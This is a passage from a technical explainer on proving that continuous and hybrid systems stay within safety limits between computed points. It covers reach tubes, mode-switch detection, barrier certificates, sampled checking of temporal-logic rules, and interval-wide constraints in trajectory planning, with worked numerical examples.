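Doubling also gives a tighter enclosure than applying the formula for Ω₀ directly to a long step. The software encloses the first half of the step, moves that set forward to cover the second half, and takes the hull of both. For the circling point, the hull of the two 0.1 s sets reaches only 1.005 m, so the software could prove the 1.01 m limit with a single 0.2 s step.

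Bjørn and colleagues compared their method with two established methods that use fixed steps. They set the fixed step to the shortest that their method could choose and ran each model for 20 time units.

| Model | State variables | Steps, variable | Steps, fixed | Time, variable | Times, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | 8 | 2,503 | 20,000 | 0.018 s | 0.065 s and 0.19 s |
| Heat | 200 | 28 | 20,000 | 0.18 s | 4.71 s and 9.00 s |
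| Space station | 270 | 1,042 | 33,334 | 0.33 s | 2.87 s; the other method failed |
| MNA1 | 578 | 971 | 50,000 | 2.57 s | 123 s and 688 s |

In the Heat model, the average step was about 0.7 time units, roughly 700 times the fixed step. Steps this long depended on the tighter enclosure. When Bjørn and colleagues applied the original formula separately to each step length, the proof failed even with steps no longer than 0.002, because errors in the accumulated input effects grew too large. The method saves less when the tube stays close to the unsafe region, and a tube calculated for one safety limit may be too loose to prove another.

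### When the proof fails

A proof can fail even when the system is safe. The tube contains states the system can never reach, and those may be the only ones that overlap the unsafe region, as with the 1.01 m limit and the single 0.2 s step. This happened with the space station model, where one of the fixed-step methods could not prove the ±0.0007 limit but the other two methods did.

Shorter steps often allow a computation to prove safety, but not always. Bjørn and colleagues point out that the failed method might not have succeeded with shorter steps, because its errors can accumulate over the additional steps. They prove that their own method succeeds whenever a version that always uses the shortest permitted step would.

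To show that a system is unsafe, one has to find an actual violation. For the 0.998 m limit, the position at 0.1 s is enough. One can also compute an inner approximation, a set that contains only reachable states, and check whether any of them is unsafe. *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (2022) uses both inner and outer approximations. A system that only just touches its limit can remain undecided, because the outer set may always extend slightly past the limit and the inner set may always stop slightly short.

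### Missed mode switches

Hybrid systems combine continuous change with switches in behaviour that happen when some condition becomes true. For example, a thermostat turns on a heater, or a ball hits the floor and bounces. If a computation misses a switch, everything it calculates afterwards may be wrong.

Simulators usually look for switches by testing whether some quantity has changed sign during a step. MathWorks' *Zero-Crossing Detection*, part of the manual for its simulation program Simulink, warns that the solver steps over a crossing if the sign is the same at both ends of the step. In the manual's bouncing-ball example, the simulator detected 44 crossings at one component in the last half second with an error tolerance of 0.001, but only 24 with a looser tolerance of 0.01.

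A tighter error tolerance does not always stop a solver from stepping over a brief event. Kim, Malik and Roop (2025), in *Frequency Automata*, simulated a steering wheel that should turn back and forth between two limits. It turns one way at 0.1 radians per second until the cosine of its angle falls to −0.99, then the other way at 4 radians per second until the cosine rises to 0.99. At the higher speed, the wheel passes through the zone where the cosine exceeds 0.99 in about 0.07 s. The standard solver stepped over this zone even with an error tolerance of 10⁻¹², and the simulated wheel kept turning past its limit. The tolerance probably failed to shorten the solver's steps because the wheel turns at a constant speed, and a solver can calculate that motion accurately with steps of any length.

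Limiting the step to at most 0.01 s made the simulation correct, but it took 5,000 steps instead of 62. Kim and colleagues propose a method that chooses its steps to land on the switching point, and it took only 38. The user must know in advance the angle at which each switch happens.

A simulator can also miss a switch because of its detector's tolerance. Broman (2017), in *Hybrid Simulation Safety*, describes a simulated ball that bounces lower and lower and then falls through the floor. The detector registers a new impact only if the ball has first risen above a small threshold, and the last bounce, less than a billionth of a unit high, stayed below it. Broman argues that the simulator is at fault, though modellers have traditionally blamed the model, and that it should stop with an error message or let the modeller specify what happens next. Broman considers it most harmful that the simulator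 carries on without a warning and produces a plausible graph.

A method that covers all starting states can also miss mode switches. In *Rigorous Simulation-Based Analysis of Linear Hybrid Systems*, Bak and Duggirala (2017) extend their method to hybrid systems. In about ten minutes, they analyse a system with over 1,000 state variables, built from copies of a helicopter model. But they test the switching conditions only at the time steps, so the software switches modes slightly late if the system crosses a threshold and stays beyond it, and may miss the switch if the condition holds only briefly.

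### Finding every switch

A guaranteed method tests the switching condition on an enclosure of the whole time step, which is a set containing every state the system could reach during that step. *Computing Flowpipe of Nonlinear Hybrid Systems with Numerical Methods* (Bouissou, Mimram and Chapoutot, 2013) does this for nonlinear systems, where no single matrix maps every state to its later value.

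The software finds the enclosure by guessing and checking. Suppose ẋ = x², x starts at 1, and the step is 0.1 s. The software guesses that x stays between 1 and 1.2. Then its speed is between 1 and 1.44, so it can rise by at most 0.144 during the step, to 1.144. Since this is inside the guessed range, the guess holds for the entire step. Repeating the calculation with the range 1 to 1.144 lowers the upper bound to about 1.131, and the true final value is about 1.111. If the first result had fallen outside the guessed range, the software would have tried a wider range or a shorter step.

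If the switching condition is false for every state in the enclosure, no switch can have happened. Otherwise, the software divides the step into smaller intervals and tests each with a more precise enclosure. This can show that the system crossed the boundary twice within one step, or that the original enclosure was too loose. If the intervals reach their minimum length and the test is still inconclusive, the software continues the computation both with and without a switch.

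The guarantee therefore requires extra computation whenever the outcome is uncertain. Bouissou and colleagues give times for both their tool and an established one on six systems, and theirs was faster on all six, including a water tank that took 4 seconds instead of 317. But they note that it handled some other examples poorly, especially those where many switches could happen at the same time. The method also assumes that only finitely many switches occur, which excludes Zeno behaviour.

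### Sampled controllers and neural networks

A digital controller that updates at fixed times also creates a hybrid system, since each update changes the command suddenly. These switches are easier to handle because the clock determines when they happen. *Efficient reachability analysis of parametric linear hybrid systems with time-triggered transitions* (Forets, Freire and Schilling, 2020) uses this to analyse an electric car brake with a sampled controller. It computes a reach tube until the next update, applies the controller's update to the resulting set, and starts a new tube from there.

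The method used by Forets and colleagues also allows for updates that come slightly early or late. The software collects every part of the tube that the system could occupy when the update arrives, and applies the update to all of it. Their analysis of the brake took less than a minute, compared with twelve hours for an earlier one.

The same loop works if the controller is a neural network, but the software must then also enclose the commands that the network could give for any state in the set. Here is a network with one neuron for the cart that approaches a wall and updates its speed every 0.1 s:

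u = 2 − max(0, 2 − 5d).

This sets the speed u to 5d, up to a maximum of 2 m/s. The function max(0, z), called a ReLU, is the most common building block of such controllers.

Suppose the cart starts between 0.1 m and 0.2 m from the wall. The network's command is then between 0.5 and 1 m/s. If the software keeps only these two ranges, it has to allow for a cart that is 0.1 m away and moving at 1 m/s, though the network would never choose that speed there. The errors grow with each update:

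| Time | True range of d | Range from separate intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.1 to 0.2 m | 0.1 to 0.2 m |
| 0.1 s | 0.05 to 0.1 m | 0 to 0.15 m |
| 0.2 s | 0.025 to 0.05 m | −0.075 to 0.15 m |

After two updates the software can no longer rule out a crash, although the cart is safe. Dividing the starting range into smaller pieces only delays the problem. Even for the piece from 0.1 m to 0.11 m, the calculated range includes negative distances after the third period.

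The remedy is to track how the command depends on the state. Within this range the network is exactly u = 5d, so the distance halves in each period and the software obtains the true ranges. If the range includes the network's kink at d = 0.4 m, no single line describes the network, but the software can enclose it between two lines. For distances from 0.3 m to 0.5 m, parallel lines leave an uncertainty of up to 0.25 m/s in the command, and thus up to 0.025 m in the cart's position after one period. A large network may have thousands of neurons with kinks within the range, and the resulting uncertainty can grow from layer to layer and from one update to the next.

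For this cart, the analysis only needs to calculate the distance at each update, because the distance cannot increase while the command stays constant. Most machines can swing or curve between updates, so the analysis also needs a reach tube for every sampling period. Without these tubes, the analysis would prove the network safe only at the samples.

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate is a proof of safety that doesn't require time steps at all. It is a function h of the state that meets three conditions: h is zero or positive for every starting state, negative for every unsafe state, and satisfies

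ḣ ≥ −α(h)

for every state in the region of interest and every possible input. This is the barrier condition used in controller design, except that there a controller had to find some command that satisfied it, whereas here it must hold whatever the input does. Since h cannot fall below zero, no trajectory can reach an unsafe state.

For the point on the circle and the limit p ≤ 1.01 m, we can use

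h = 1.01² − p² − q².

h starts at 0.0201 and is negative wherever p exceeds 1.01 m. Its rate of change is −2p(−q) − 2q(p) = 0, so h never changes. This proves that the point stays within the limit forever, whereas the reach tube covered only 0.2 s. The certificate also covers every starting position within 1.01 m of the centre.

If a disturbance can push the point at up to 0.1 m/s in any direction, this certificate no longer works, because repeated pushes could drive the point outwards. But if friction also adds −cp to ṗ and −cq to q̇, it pulls the point inwards at 1.01c m/s when the point is 1.01 m from the centre. If c is at least 0.1/1.01 ≈ 0.099 per second, this pull is at least as strong as any push, so the point cannot get past 1.01 m.

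A certificate for a sampled controller has to include the command it is holding and the time τ since the last update. For the cart with the neural network, let

h = d − u(T − τ),

which is the distance from the wall that the cart will have at the next update. Between updates, d falls at the rate u and u(T − τ) falls at the same rate, so h stays constant. Just before an update, τ = T and h = d. The network then chooses a new speed of at most 5d, and with T = 0.1 s the new value of h is at least d − 0.5d = 0.5d. So if h starts at zero or above, it stays there. Since the cart never reverses, d is at least as large as h, and the cart cannot pass the wall at any moment. This argument covers every starting distance. With the gain of 20 that caused a crash earlier, the new h could be d − 2d = −d, and the proof fails, as it should.

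Finding a suitable h is usually much harder than checking one. For systems with polynomial equations, software can search for coefficients of a polynomial h that make the required expressions sums of squares, which cannot be negative. The number of coefficients rises quickly with the number of state variables and the degree of the polynomial. The method of Chaubey and colleagues, described earlier, extends this approach to robots whose equations are not polynomial. If the search finds nothing, the system may still be safe, because a function of a different form might work.

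Engineers can also train a neural network to serve as h. The training tests the three conditions only at sample states, so the trained function may violate them between samples. It becomes a certificate only once a further calculation shows that the conditions hold everywhere, for example by bounding h and ḣ over small boxes that together cover the region.

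## What does a sampled record prove about the continuous behaviour?

A reach tube covers every run of a system, but it requires a model that software can analyse. Many systems are too large or complicated for that, and engineers then prefer simulation and testing, as *Qualitative and Quantitative Monitoring of Spatio-Temporal Properties with SSTL* (Nenzi, Bortolussi and colleagues, 2017) notes. Each test records one run, sampled at separate instants. Many paths pass through the same samples, so the record proves nothing about the moments between them unless we know something else about the signal, such as how far it can move between samples or how long each condition lasts once it becomes true or false.

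### Rules about time

Some safety rules set a deadline or an order of events. Engineers write such rules in temporal logic, a family of formal languages for stating when conditions must be true. In this table, p and q are conditions that are true or false at each moment, and a and b mark the start and end of a time window.

| Rule | It holds at time t if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| always[a, b] p | p is true at every moment from t + a to t + b | The cart stays off the strip for the next 10 s |
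| eventually[a, b] p | p is true at some moment from t + a to t + b | The cart stops within 2 s |
| p until[a, b] q | q is true at some moment t′ in the window, and p is true at every moment from t up to t′ | The door stays locked until the cart stops, within 2 s |

*Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-Time Systems* (Das, Monir and colleagues, 2026) uses Signal Temporal Logic, a version of temporal logic whose basic conditions have the form h(x) ≥ 0, like those that describe safe sets.

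Rules can also contain other rules. *Synchronous Signal Temporal Logic for Decidable Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Roop, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that whenever the heart's upper chambers (the atria) activate, its lower chambers (the ventricles) must activate between 180 and 240 milliseconds later. This is an "eventually" rule inside an "always" rule.

### Errors in both directions

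A program that checks a sampled record replaces "every moment" in a rule with "every sample", which makes the rule easier to pass, and "some moment" with "some sample", which makes it harder.

The cart described earlier crosses a narrow strip between readings at 1.0 m and 1.2 m. If the strip is off limits, the cart breaks an "always" rule, but the record satisfies it because no sample falls inside the strip. If the strip is a scanner that the cart has to pass within 0.1 s, the same record fails an "eventually" rule that the cart met. *A Theory of Sampling for Continuous-time Metric Temporal Logic* (Furia and Rossi, 2018) gives a more extreme example, in which a condition keeps switching on and off. The condition is true at some point in every window the rule covers, but false at every sample.

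Checking an "until" rule on samples can produce both kinds of error. If the door unlocks briefly between samples while the cart is moving, the rule is broken but the record may still satisfy it. The record may also violate a rule that was met, if the cart stops and moves off again between two samples.

A window can also contain no samples. Fainekos and Pappas (2007) point out in *Robust Sampling for MITL Specifications* that the record then automatically satisfies a rule about every moment between 1 and 2 seconds from now, because there is nothing to check. The same record would automatically fail an "eventually" rule with that window.

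### Robustness

A verdict of true or false does not show how close the run came to the opposite verdict. Robustness, ρ, measures this. For a basic condition h(x) ≥ 0, the robustness at time t is h(x(t)). For longer rules,

ρ(always[a, b] p) = the smallest ρ(p) in the window,

ρ(eventually[a, b] p) = the largest ρ(p) in the window.

For each moment t′ in the window, we take the smaller of q's robustness at t′ and p's lowest robustness before t′. The robustness of "p until q" is the largest of these values. A signal satisfies a rule if the rule's robustness is positive and violates it if the robustness is negative.

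Suppose a cart measures its distance from a wall as 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3 m. The rule "always at least 0.05 m away" has robustness 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15 m. The rule "eventually within 0.25 m" has robustness 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05 m.

Das and colleagues prove that a small change in the signal can cause only a proportionally small change in robustness, provided that each h has a Lipschitz constant. This is because a minimum or maximum cannot change by more than the largest change among its inputs. If h measures distance, shifting the signal by at most ε at every moment changes the robustness by at most ε. All three of the cart's readings could therefore be wrong by 0.1 m without changing the verdict on the "always" rule, but the "eventually" rule might then fail.

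### When the margin covers the gap

Fainekos and Pappas use robustness to extend a verdict from the samples to the whole signal. Their theorem covers rules in Metric Interval Temporal Logic, which doesn't allow windows that consist of a single instant. Let Δ be the longest gap between consecutive samples. The theorem has three conditions:

1. There is a known limit E(τ) on how far the signal can move in any time τ, and this limit never decreases as τ grows. For a signal with slope at most L, we can use E(τ) = Lτ.
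2. Δ is shorter than every time window in the rule, including after the adjustment below. A gap of less than a third of the shortest window is enough. A finite recording must also end less than Δ after its last sample.
3. If the recording is finite, every window in the rule is finite too, and the recording is longer than the total time that the adjusted rule covers.

The adjustment makes the rule stricter. It shortens each "eventually" or "until" window by Δ at both ends and lengthens each "always" window by Δ at both ends. If the robustness of the adjusted rule, calculated from the samples, satisfies

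ρ > E(Δ),

then the continuous signal satisfies the original rule.

The margin ensures that a condition that is true at a sample stays true throughout the gaps on both sides of it. A "p until q" rule may need this for the full gap, because the samples may show p only up to the one before q becomes true, and the margin at that sample must then guarantee p all the way to q. For a simple "always" rule, a margin above E(Δ/2) is enough, because every moment between two samples is within Δ/2 of one of them.

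If the margin is too small, the theorem doesn't establish whether the signal satisfies the rule. Fainekos and Pappas suggest sampling more often, or adjusting the sampling step during the run according to the robustness. They also mention methods for estimating a signal's Lipschitz constant from its recorded values, but these estimates may miss a steep section between samples.

### A signal with a hidden peak

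One of the examples in the paper is the signal

s(t) = sin t + sin 2t,

with a sample every 0.2 time units. Its slope is cos t + 2 cos 2t, which never exceeds 3 in size, so E(0.2) = 0.6. The rule is that whenever s reaches 1.5 during the first 9π/2 time units, it must fall to −1 or below between π and 2π time units later. Fainekos and Pappas calculate a robustness of 0.7428, which is more than 0.6, so the continuous signal satisfies the rule. The figure comes from the signal's third deep trough, where the lowest sample is −1.7428.

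A simpler rule requires s to stay at or below some limit from t = 0 to t = 6. The largest sample is 1.751, at t = 1. Every instant is within 0.1 of a sample, so the signal can rise at most 0.3 above the nearest one. A limit of 2.1 is about 0.35 above the largest sample, which is more than 0.3, so the samples prove that the signal stays below it throughout.

With a limit of 1.755, every sample still passes, but the signal exceeds the limit between the samples at t = 0.8 and 1.0. It is above the limit from about t = 0.889 to 0.983 and peaks at about 1.760 near t = 0.94. The largest sample is only 0.004 below the limit, so the theorem is rightly inconclusive.

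How low a limit we can certify depends on what we know about the signal and how we use it:

| Calculation | Lowest limit it can certify |
|---|---|
| General theorem, margin above 0.6 | 2.351 |
| Distance to the nearest sample, margin of 0.3 | 2.051 |
| Both neighbouring samples, slope at most 3 | 2.034 |
| Both neighbouring samples, second derivative at most 5 | 1.776 |

The third calculation is Lee and Kim's clearance test with the limit in place of an obstacle. Between samples s₁ and s₂, the signal can reach at most (s₁ + s₂ + 3Δ)/2. The last calculation assumes a bound on how sharply the signal can bend. If its second derivative is at most M in size, the signal can rise above the straight line between two samples by at most MΔ²/8, which here is 5 × 0.04/8 = 0.025. As with the controller margins of Breeden and colleagues, bounding the second derivative gives a much tighter result than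 bounding the slope.

With a step of 0.2, none of these calculations can certify a limit of 1.77, although the signal stays within it. With a step of 0.1, the second-derivative calculation can certify it. The smaller step also adds a sample at t = 0.9, where the value of 1.757 shows that the signal violates the 1.755 limit.

A larger margin allows a longer step. In another example, Fainekos and Pappas add noise of up to 0.1 to the same signal and sample it every 0.5 time units. Noise can jump, so the noisy signal has no limit on its slope, but two values a time τ apart can still differ by at most 3τ + 0.2, which is 1.7 for τ = 0.5. The rule requires the signal to stay between −4 and 4, and to be at or below zero at some time between 3π and 4π. The sampled signal satisfies this rule with a robustness of 1.7372, which is just above 1.7, so the samples prove that the continuous signal satisfies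 it too.

They also test a simulated feedback system whose output has to settle near zero. The rule passes with a margin of 0.2372 against a required 0.2182, but they treat the simulation as exact. An error of 0.02 in the simulated values would be larger than the 0.019 difference, so a proof about the real system would have to include the simulation error in E.

### Conditions that last at least one period

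Furia and Rossi assume that conditions change slowly, instead of using distances. If the sampling period is δ, every combination of true and false conditions must last at least δ. A condition therefore cannot become true and then false again between two samples, and two conditions must change either at the same moment or at least δ apart.

For the cart and the strip, this assumption gives the earlier rule T ≤ w/v, since a crossing must last at least one sampling period. The assumption suits a traffic light or a valve with a known minimum switching time. It is harder to justify for a smoothly varying quantity, which can exceed its limit very briefly. In the sine example, the signal is above 1.755 for about 0.09 time units and above 1.76 for less than 0.02.

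Under this assumption, Furia and Rossi prove that all "flat" rules survive sampling, with small changes to their windows. A rule is flat if it has no temporal operator inside another. The heart rule counts as flat because its outer "always" is already included in their requirement that each rule hold at every moment.

If the sampled record violates a flat rule, the continuous run violated it too. This holds without changing the rule when the endpoints of its time windows are whole numbers of sampling periods. Otherwise, the endpoints have to be rounded.

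If the record passes, the continuous run satisfies a slightly weaker rule, in which each "eventually" window is extended by one sampling period at both ends and each "always" window is shortened by one period at both ends. For example, suppose a system takes a sample every second, and a light is on up to and including t = 0, off until t = 4, and then on again. The rule requires the light to be on at some time between 2 and 5 seconds from now. At t = −2, the window runs from 0 to 3 and includes the sample at 0, when the light is on. At t = −1, it runs from 1 to 4 and includes the sample at 4, when the light is on again. But at t = −1.5, it runs from 0.5 to 3.5, and the light is off the whole time. The weaker rule still holds at t = −1.5, because its window of 1 to 6 seconds from now runs from −0.5 to 4.5.

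For the heart rule with samples every millisecond, a passing record proves that the delay is between 179 and 241 milliseconds. To prove the original 180 to 240, the record has to pass with a window of 181 to 239. Fainekos and Pappas's adjustment gives the same window.

A sampled check can misjudge a rule that contains another timed rule, even when every basic condition lasts long enough to be sampled. Suppose samples are taken every second, and the rule is that at some time the light must stay on for the next full second. If the light is on from t = 0.1 to t = 1.6, the continuous run satisfies the rule. The sampled version fails because it requires the light to be on at two samples in a row, and the light is on only at the t = 1 sample. The light was on for more than one sampling period, but the inner statement "the light will stay on for the next second" was true only from t = 0.1 to t =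 0.6, between two samples.

Nested rules without time windows, such as "the light will eventually stay on forever", avoid this problem because they can become true or false only when some basic condition changes. Furia and Rossi prove that if the continuous run satisfies such a rule, so do its samples. A record that breaks the rule therefore proves that the run broke it too. They do not prove the converse for nested rules, so a record that satisfies the rule may not prove that the run did.

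They also use these results to verify a system described by a set of rules. Their software solves one discrete-time problem that can prove the desired property and another that can disprove it, but sometimes neither gives an answer. In one example, a condition stays true forever once it becomes true, and the property is that whenever it is true, it will still be true one time unit later. The property obviously holds, but the method cannot prove it with any sampling period until they rewrite the system's description in an equivalent form.

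### Synchronous Signal Temporal Logic

Roop and colleagues make a stronger assumption. They divide time into ticks of length Δt and assume that each signal keeps the same value from the start of a tick until just before the next one. They call this the Signal Invariance Hypothesis. Checking the start of each tick is then equivalent to checking every moment, so no robustness margin is needed.

In their logic, a time window becomes a range of ticks. With ticks of one millisecond, the heart rule requires that if the atria activate at tick 625, the ventricles are active at some tick from 805 to 865. Software can then check every run of a finite model. In general, no algorithm can do this for Signal Temporal Logic in continuous time.

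The sine example breaks this assumption. The signal rises to 1.760 between the samples at t = 0.8 and t = 1, exceeding the 1.755 limit, whereas the assumption would keep it at its sampled value of 1.717 until t = 1. Roop and colleagues suggest that sampling at or above the Nyquist rate, twice the signal's highest frequency, prevents such losses. This signal is sampled at nearly eight times that rate. Sampling at the Nyquist rate makes it possible to reconstruct a signal between samples, but the signal can still change there.

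The hypothesis is also stricter than necessary. The abstract describes it as necessary and sufficient for the equivalence, but the proof shows only that it is sufficient. The sine signal changes within every tick, yet its samples give the correct verdict for a limit of 2.1. For a simple "always" rule, it is enough that the condition stays true or stays false throughout each tick.

Even when the signals are constant within each tick, the theorem fails for some "until" rules. For example, a rule might require a door to stay locked until a cart stops, and the cart to stop between one and two ticks from now. Suppose the door is locked and the cart is moving throughout the first tick, and the door is unlocked and the cart is stationary throughout the second. The rule holds at the start of the first tick, because the door stays locked until the cart stops. It fails halfway through that tick, because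 the earliest permitted stopping time is then halfway through the second tick, when the door has already been unlocked for half a tick. The discrete version gives "satisfied" for both moments. This matters when the "until" rule is inside an "always" rule, which also covers moments in the middle of a tick. The heart rule avoids this problem because it has no such condition on what happens before the ventricles activate.

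Roop and colleagues checked the heart rule on a model with 33 connected nodes. The software took about 66 seconds and found no violation in the healthy heart, although limited memory restricted the search to a depth of 200,000 steps. The model violated the rule when they introduced any of three conduction blocks, which stop the electrical signal from passing between parts of the heart.

The model calculates a new value once per millisecond, so it satisfies the hypothesis by construction, but the voltages in a real heart change continuously. If each activation appears in the record at the first tick after it happens, a recorded delay of 240 milliseconds could mean a true delay of almost 241, which would break the rule. A pulse shorter than a millisecond might not appear in the record.

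## How do planners keep a path legal between its computed points?

A planner chooses a path before the machine moves, so it can rule out violations in advance. In trajectory optimisation, software searches for the commands that take a machine from start to goal using the least fuel, time or effort while obeying constraints. The constraints apply at every instant, but an optimiser can handle only a finite number of unknowns and conditions. Most programs therefore divide the path into intervals and impose the constraints only at the endpoints, called nodes.

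*Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-Time Constraint Satisfaction* (Elango, Luo and colleagues, 2024) calls these direct methods. Indirect methods start from the mathematical conditions for a best continuous path, so they produce paths that are legal throughout, but they work only for a limited range of constraints. *Box-iLQR* (2026) points out that when a direct method holds a command constant between nodes, the command stays within its limits but the state may not.

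### Cutting corners

A violation between nodes carries no penalty in the optimisation and often saves fuel or distance, so the optimal solution tends to include one. Suppose a small robot moves in straight lines between nodes 1 m apart and has to get round a pillar of radius 1 m. A short route has its nodes on the pillar's surface, and between them it cuts 1 − √(1 − 0.5²) ≈ 0.13 m into the pillar. If the nodes could be more than 2 m apart, the robot could go straight through the middle.

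One remedy is a finer grid. With nodes 0.5 m apart, the robot cuts in by only 0.03 m, but no finite number of nodes removes the error. Each new node also adds unknowns and a constraint for each obstacle. *FACTO* (2026), a planner for robot arms, criticises node-based methods because both their safety and their running time depend on the density of the nodes. Some programs add nodes only where they find a violation and then solve the problem again, a method called mesh refinement.

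Planners can also tighten the constraints at the nodes. If every node is at least 0.118 m from the pillar, which has a radius of 1 m, a straight 1 m segment between two nodes cannot enter it, because the segment stays at least √(1.118² − 0.5²) = 1 m from the pillar's centre. If the planner knows only that the robot travels at most 1 m between nodes, Lee and Kim's clearance test requires a margin of 0.5 m, which would rule out any long corridor less than 1 m wide.

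### Adding up the violation

The remaining option is to constrain the whole interval. Elango and colleagues do this by adding up any violation that happens along the way. They write each constraint as g(x, u) ≤ 0, where x is the state and u the command, so g corresponds to −h in the notation used so far. The method has three steps:

1. Add a new quantity y to the state, with ẏ = max(0, g(x, u))². If there are several constraints, add up their squares.
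2. Calculate y along with the rest of the motion.
3. Require y to be the same at both ends of every interval.

Since ẏ is never negative, y never decreases. If g is continuous and reaches some value c > 0, it stays above c/2 for some time w, and y rises by at least c²w/4. So if y is equal at both ends of the interval, g ≤ 0 throughout. Conversely, if g ≤ 0 throughout, ẏ is zero and y stays constant. If the command jumps, g may jump too, and equal values of y then still allow g > 0 at isolated instants. The square makes ẏ change smoothly as g crosses zero, which solvers that use derivatives need.

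Elango and colleagues trace such reformulations back to the 1960s. Their contribution is to combine one with a fast solver, prove when that solver converges, and calculate how large a violation can remain.

### Why the solver needs a tolerance

Requiring y to be exactly equal at both ends causes trouble for the solver because it violates an assumption of standard theorems about constrained optimisation, that the constraints' slopes are independent. Where g ≤ 0, the slope of max(0, g)² is zero, so a tiny change to a legal path has no first-order effect on how much y rises. To first order, the requirement therefore repeats the equation that the solver already uses to calculate y.

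The solver also turns constraints into penalties for violating them. If the penalty is proportional to the violation, a large enough finite weight can eliminate the violation. But y grows with the square of the violation, so however large the weight, a small enough violation can lower the original objective by more than the penalty adds.

Elango and colleagues therefore allow y to rise by up to a small tolerance ε in each interval. To see how this limits the worst momentary violation, let ĝ be the peak value of g, and suppose g changes by at most ω per second. At time s after the peak, g is at least ĝ − ωs, so its square is at least ĝ² − 2ωĝs. This line falls from ĝ² to zero in a time ĝ/(2ω), and the triangle beneath it has an area of ĝ³/(4ω). If the peak comes late in the interval, the same argument works backwards in time. Since y can rise by at most ε,

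ĝ ≤ (4εω)^{1/3}.

The triangle must fit into half an interval, which it does if ε ≤ ω²Δt³/4, where Δt is the length of the shortest interval.

For ω = 1 m/s and ε = 10⁻⁴, the bound is about 7.4 cm. Because of the cube root, making ε a thousand times smaller reduces the bound only tenfold. The bound can also be loose. The cart that braked too late overran its line by 2.5 cm, which would have raised y by about 7.5 × 10⁻⁵. For that rise, the formula gives a bound of 6.7 cm.

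A planner can remove the remaining violation by requiring g to stay below −(4εω)^{1/3} instead of zero, with the same tolerance. This margin depends on ε, not on the spacing of the nodes. If ω is hard to estimate, the planner can instead solve the problem repeatedly without adding nodes, reducing ε each time until the violation is acceptable.

The guarantee still depends on calculating y accurately. Software does this by numerical integration, evaluating g at many small time steps within each interval, so it could miss a violation shorter than a step, just as simulators can miss brief events. *Smooth and Exact Parameterization of Continuous-time Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), which extends whole-interval constraints to rules such as "always" and "eventually", states its guarantee only up to the accuracy of this integration. However, these steps need much less computation than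 extra nodes because they add no unknowns to the optimisation.

### What the violations were worth

Elango and colleagues compared their method with a node-only version on the same sparse grids:

| Task | Nodes | Cost, node-only | Cost, whole interval | Limits the node-only path broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle among fixed obstacles | 10 | 5.06 | 47.91 | Minimum acceleration |
| Moon landing, with rotation | 5 | 170.1 kg of fuel | 180.5 kg | Thrust and tilt |
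| Mars landing, rocket as a point | 8 | 351 kg of fuel | 352.4 kg | Approach slope and minimum thrust |

In the obstacle task, the planner minimizes the square of the acceleration, added up over time, while the acceleration must stay at or above 0.5 m/s². The planner interpolates the command between nodes. If the acceleration is 0.5 m/s² in one direction at one node and 0.5 m/s² in the opposite direction at the next, it passes through zero halfway between them. The node-only path reduced its total by going below the minimum in this way.

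In the Mars task, the planner holds the ratio of thrust to mass constant between nodes. The rocket gets lighter as it burns fuel, so its thrust falls during each interval and can drop below the engine's minimum. This problem is convex, so a solver can find the best solution overall, and the 1.4 kg difference therefore measures what the violations saved. In the other two tasks, the solver may settle on a solution that is best only among similar ones, which could account for part of the difference.

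With ten moving obstacles, the node-only method found no physically meaningful path on the same ten-node grid, because the nodes were too far apart to capture the obstacles' motion. The whole-interval method found such a path. Elango and colleagues report that a tolerance of about 10⁻⁴ generally keeps the violation below 1%.

Their compiled software averaged 59 milliseconds for the obstacle problem and 43 for the Moon landing, fast enough to plan during flight. They did not time a node-only planner on a grid fine enough to avoid the violations, so the tests don't show how much computation their method saves. Even under their convergence proof, the solver can stop at a path that breaks some constraints, so a planner must check the result before using it.

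### Landing an aircraft

Kim, Kamath and colleagues (2024), in *Six-Degree-of-Freedom Aircraft Landing Trajectory Planning with Runway Alignment*, applied the method to a simulated 120-tonne airliner that must keep its roll and pitch within 15° of level. When they imposed these limits only at the nodes, every node was legal, but the aircraft rolled by more than 30° during the first interval. With the integral constraint, roll and pitch stayed within their limits for the whole flight. (The printed formula for these limits has its signs reversed, but the plotted angles obey the limits.)

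They treated only the roll and pitch limits this way because, in their experience, violating them caused the most erratic motion. The limits on speed, rate of rotation and angle of attack still applied only at the nodes, so the plan as a whole is not guaranteed to stay within its limits between nodes.

They also planned landings from 300 random starting conditions. The solver succeeded in 291 cases and solved the other nine after they increased its penalty weights. Solutions took 13 seconds on average. These figures show that the solver is reliable but don't measure how often the node-only version would have broken a limit.

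### Several vehicles with competing goals

*A Fast Convergent Algorithm for Solving Non-convex Partially-Decoupled Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems* (Outland and Arya, 2026) presents FALCON, a solver that plans for several vehicles, each with its own objective. It looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which no vehicle can do better by changing only its own. Each vehicle has its own y, which accumulates the cube of the violation instead of the square because the convergence proof requires a smoother function.

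FALCON found a solution in every trial of a two-car race through a sharp corner of the Formula 1 track in Austin, taking 0.87 seconds on average. A second solver, DG-SQP, succeeded in 72% of trials and took 50 seconds when it did, though part of the difference in speed came from the programming languages. A third, ALGAMES, did not converge.

None of this tests safety between time steps, because Outland and Arya did not run FALCON without the accumulated violation. The evidence for safety between steps is a plot of three robots passing through a narrowing hallway. The robots keep their distance between steps, though sometimes only by a small margin.

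Their theoretical bound also needs correcting because it reuses the cube-root formula that Elango and colleagues proved for the squared violation. For the cubed violation, the same kind of argument gives (4εω)^{1/4} for small ε. With ω = 1 m/s, ε = 10⁻⁴ and an interval of one second, a violation could rise steadily to 11.8 cm and fall back without exceeding the tolerance, though the cube-root formula gives a maximum of 7.4 cm. The violation still shrinks to zero with ε, but more slowly than they state.

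### Checking a whole motion for collisions

Many robot planners generate possible poses, connect pairs of them with short motions, and search for a collision-free route, rather than optimising a path directly. *pRRTC* (2025), a planner that runs on graphics processors, divides each connecting motion into poses at a set resolution and tests them all at once. If a motion needs 32 poses, it uses 32 parallel threads. This is fast, but the planner can miss a thin obstacle that fits between two poses.

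A planner can check the whole motion by computing its swept volume, which is all the space the robot passes through. If the swept volume does not touch an obstacle, the motion is safe. Exact swept volumes are hard to compute, and some methods take seconds to minutes for a single one, according to *Hardware-Accelerated Ray Tracing for Discrete and Continuous Collision Detection on GPUs* (2024).

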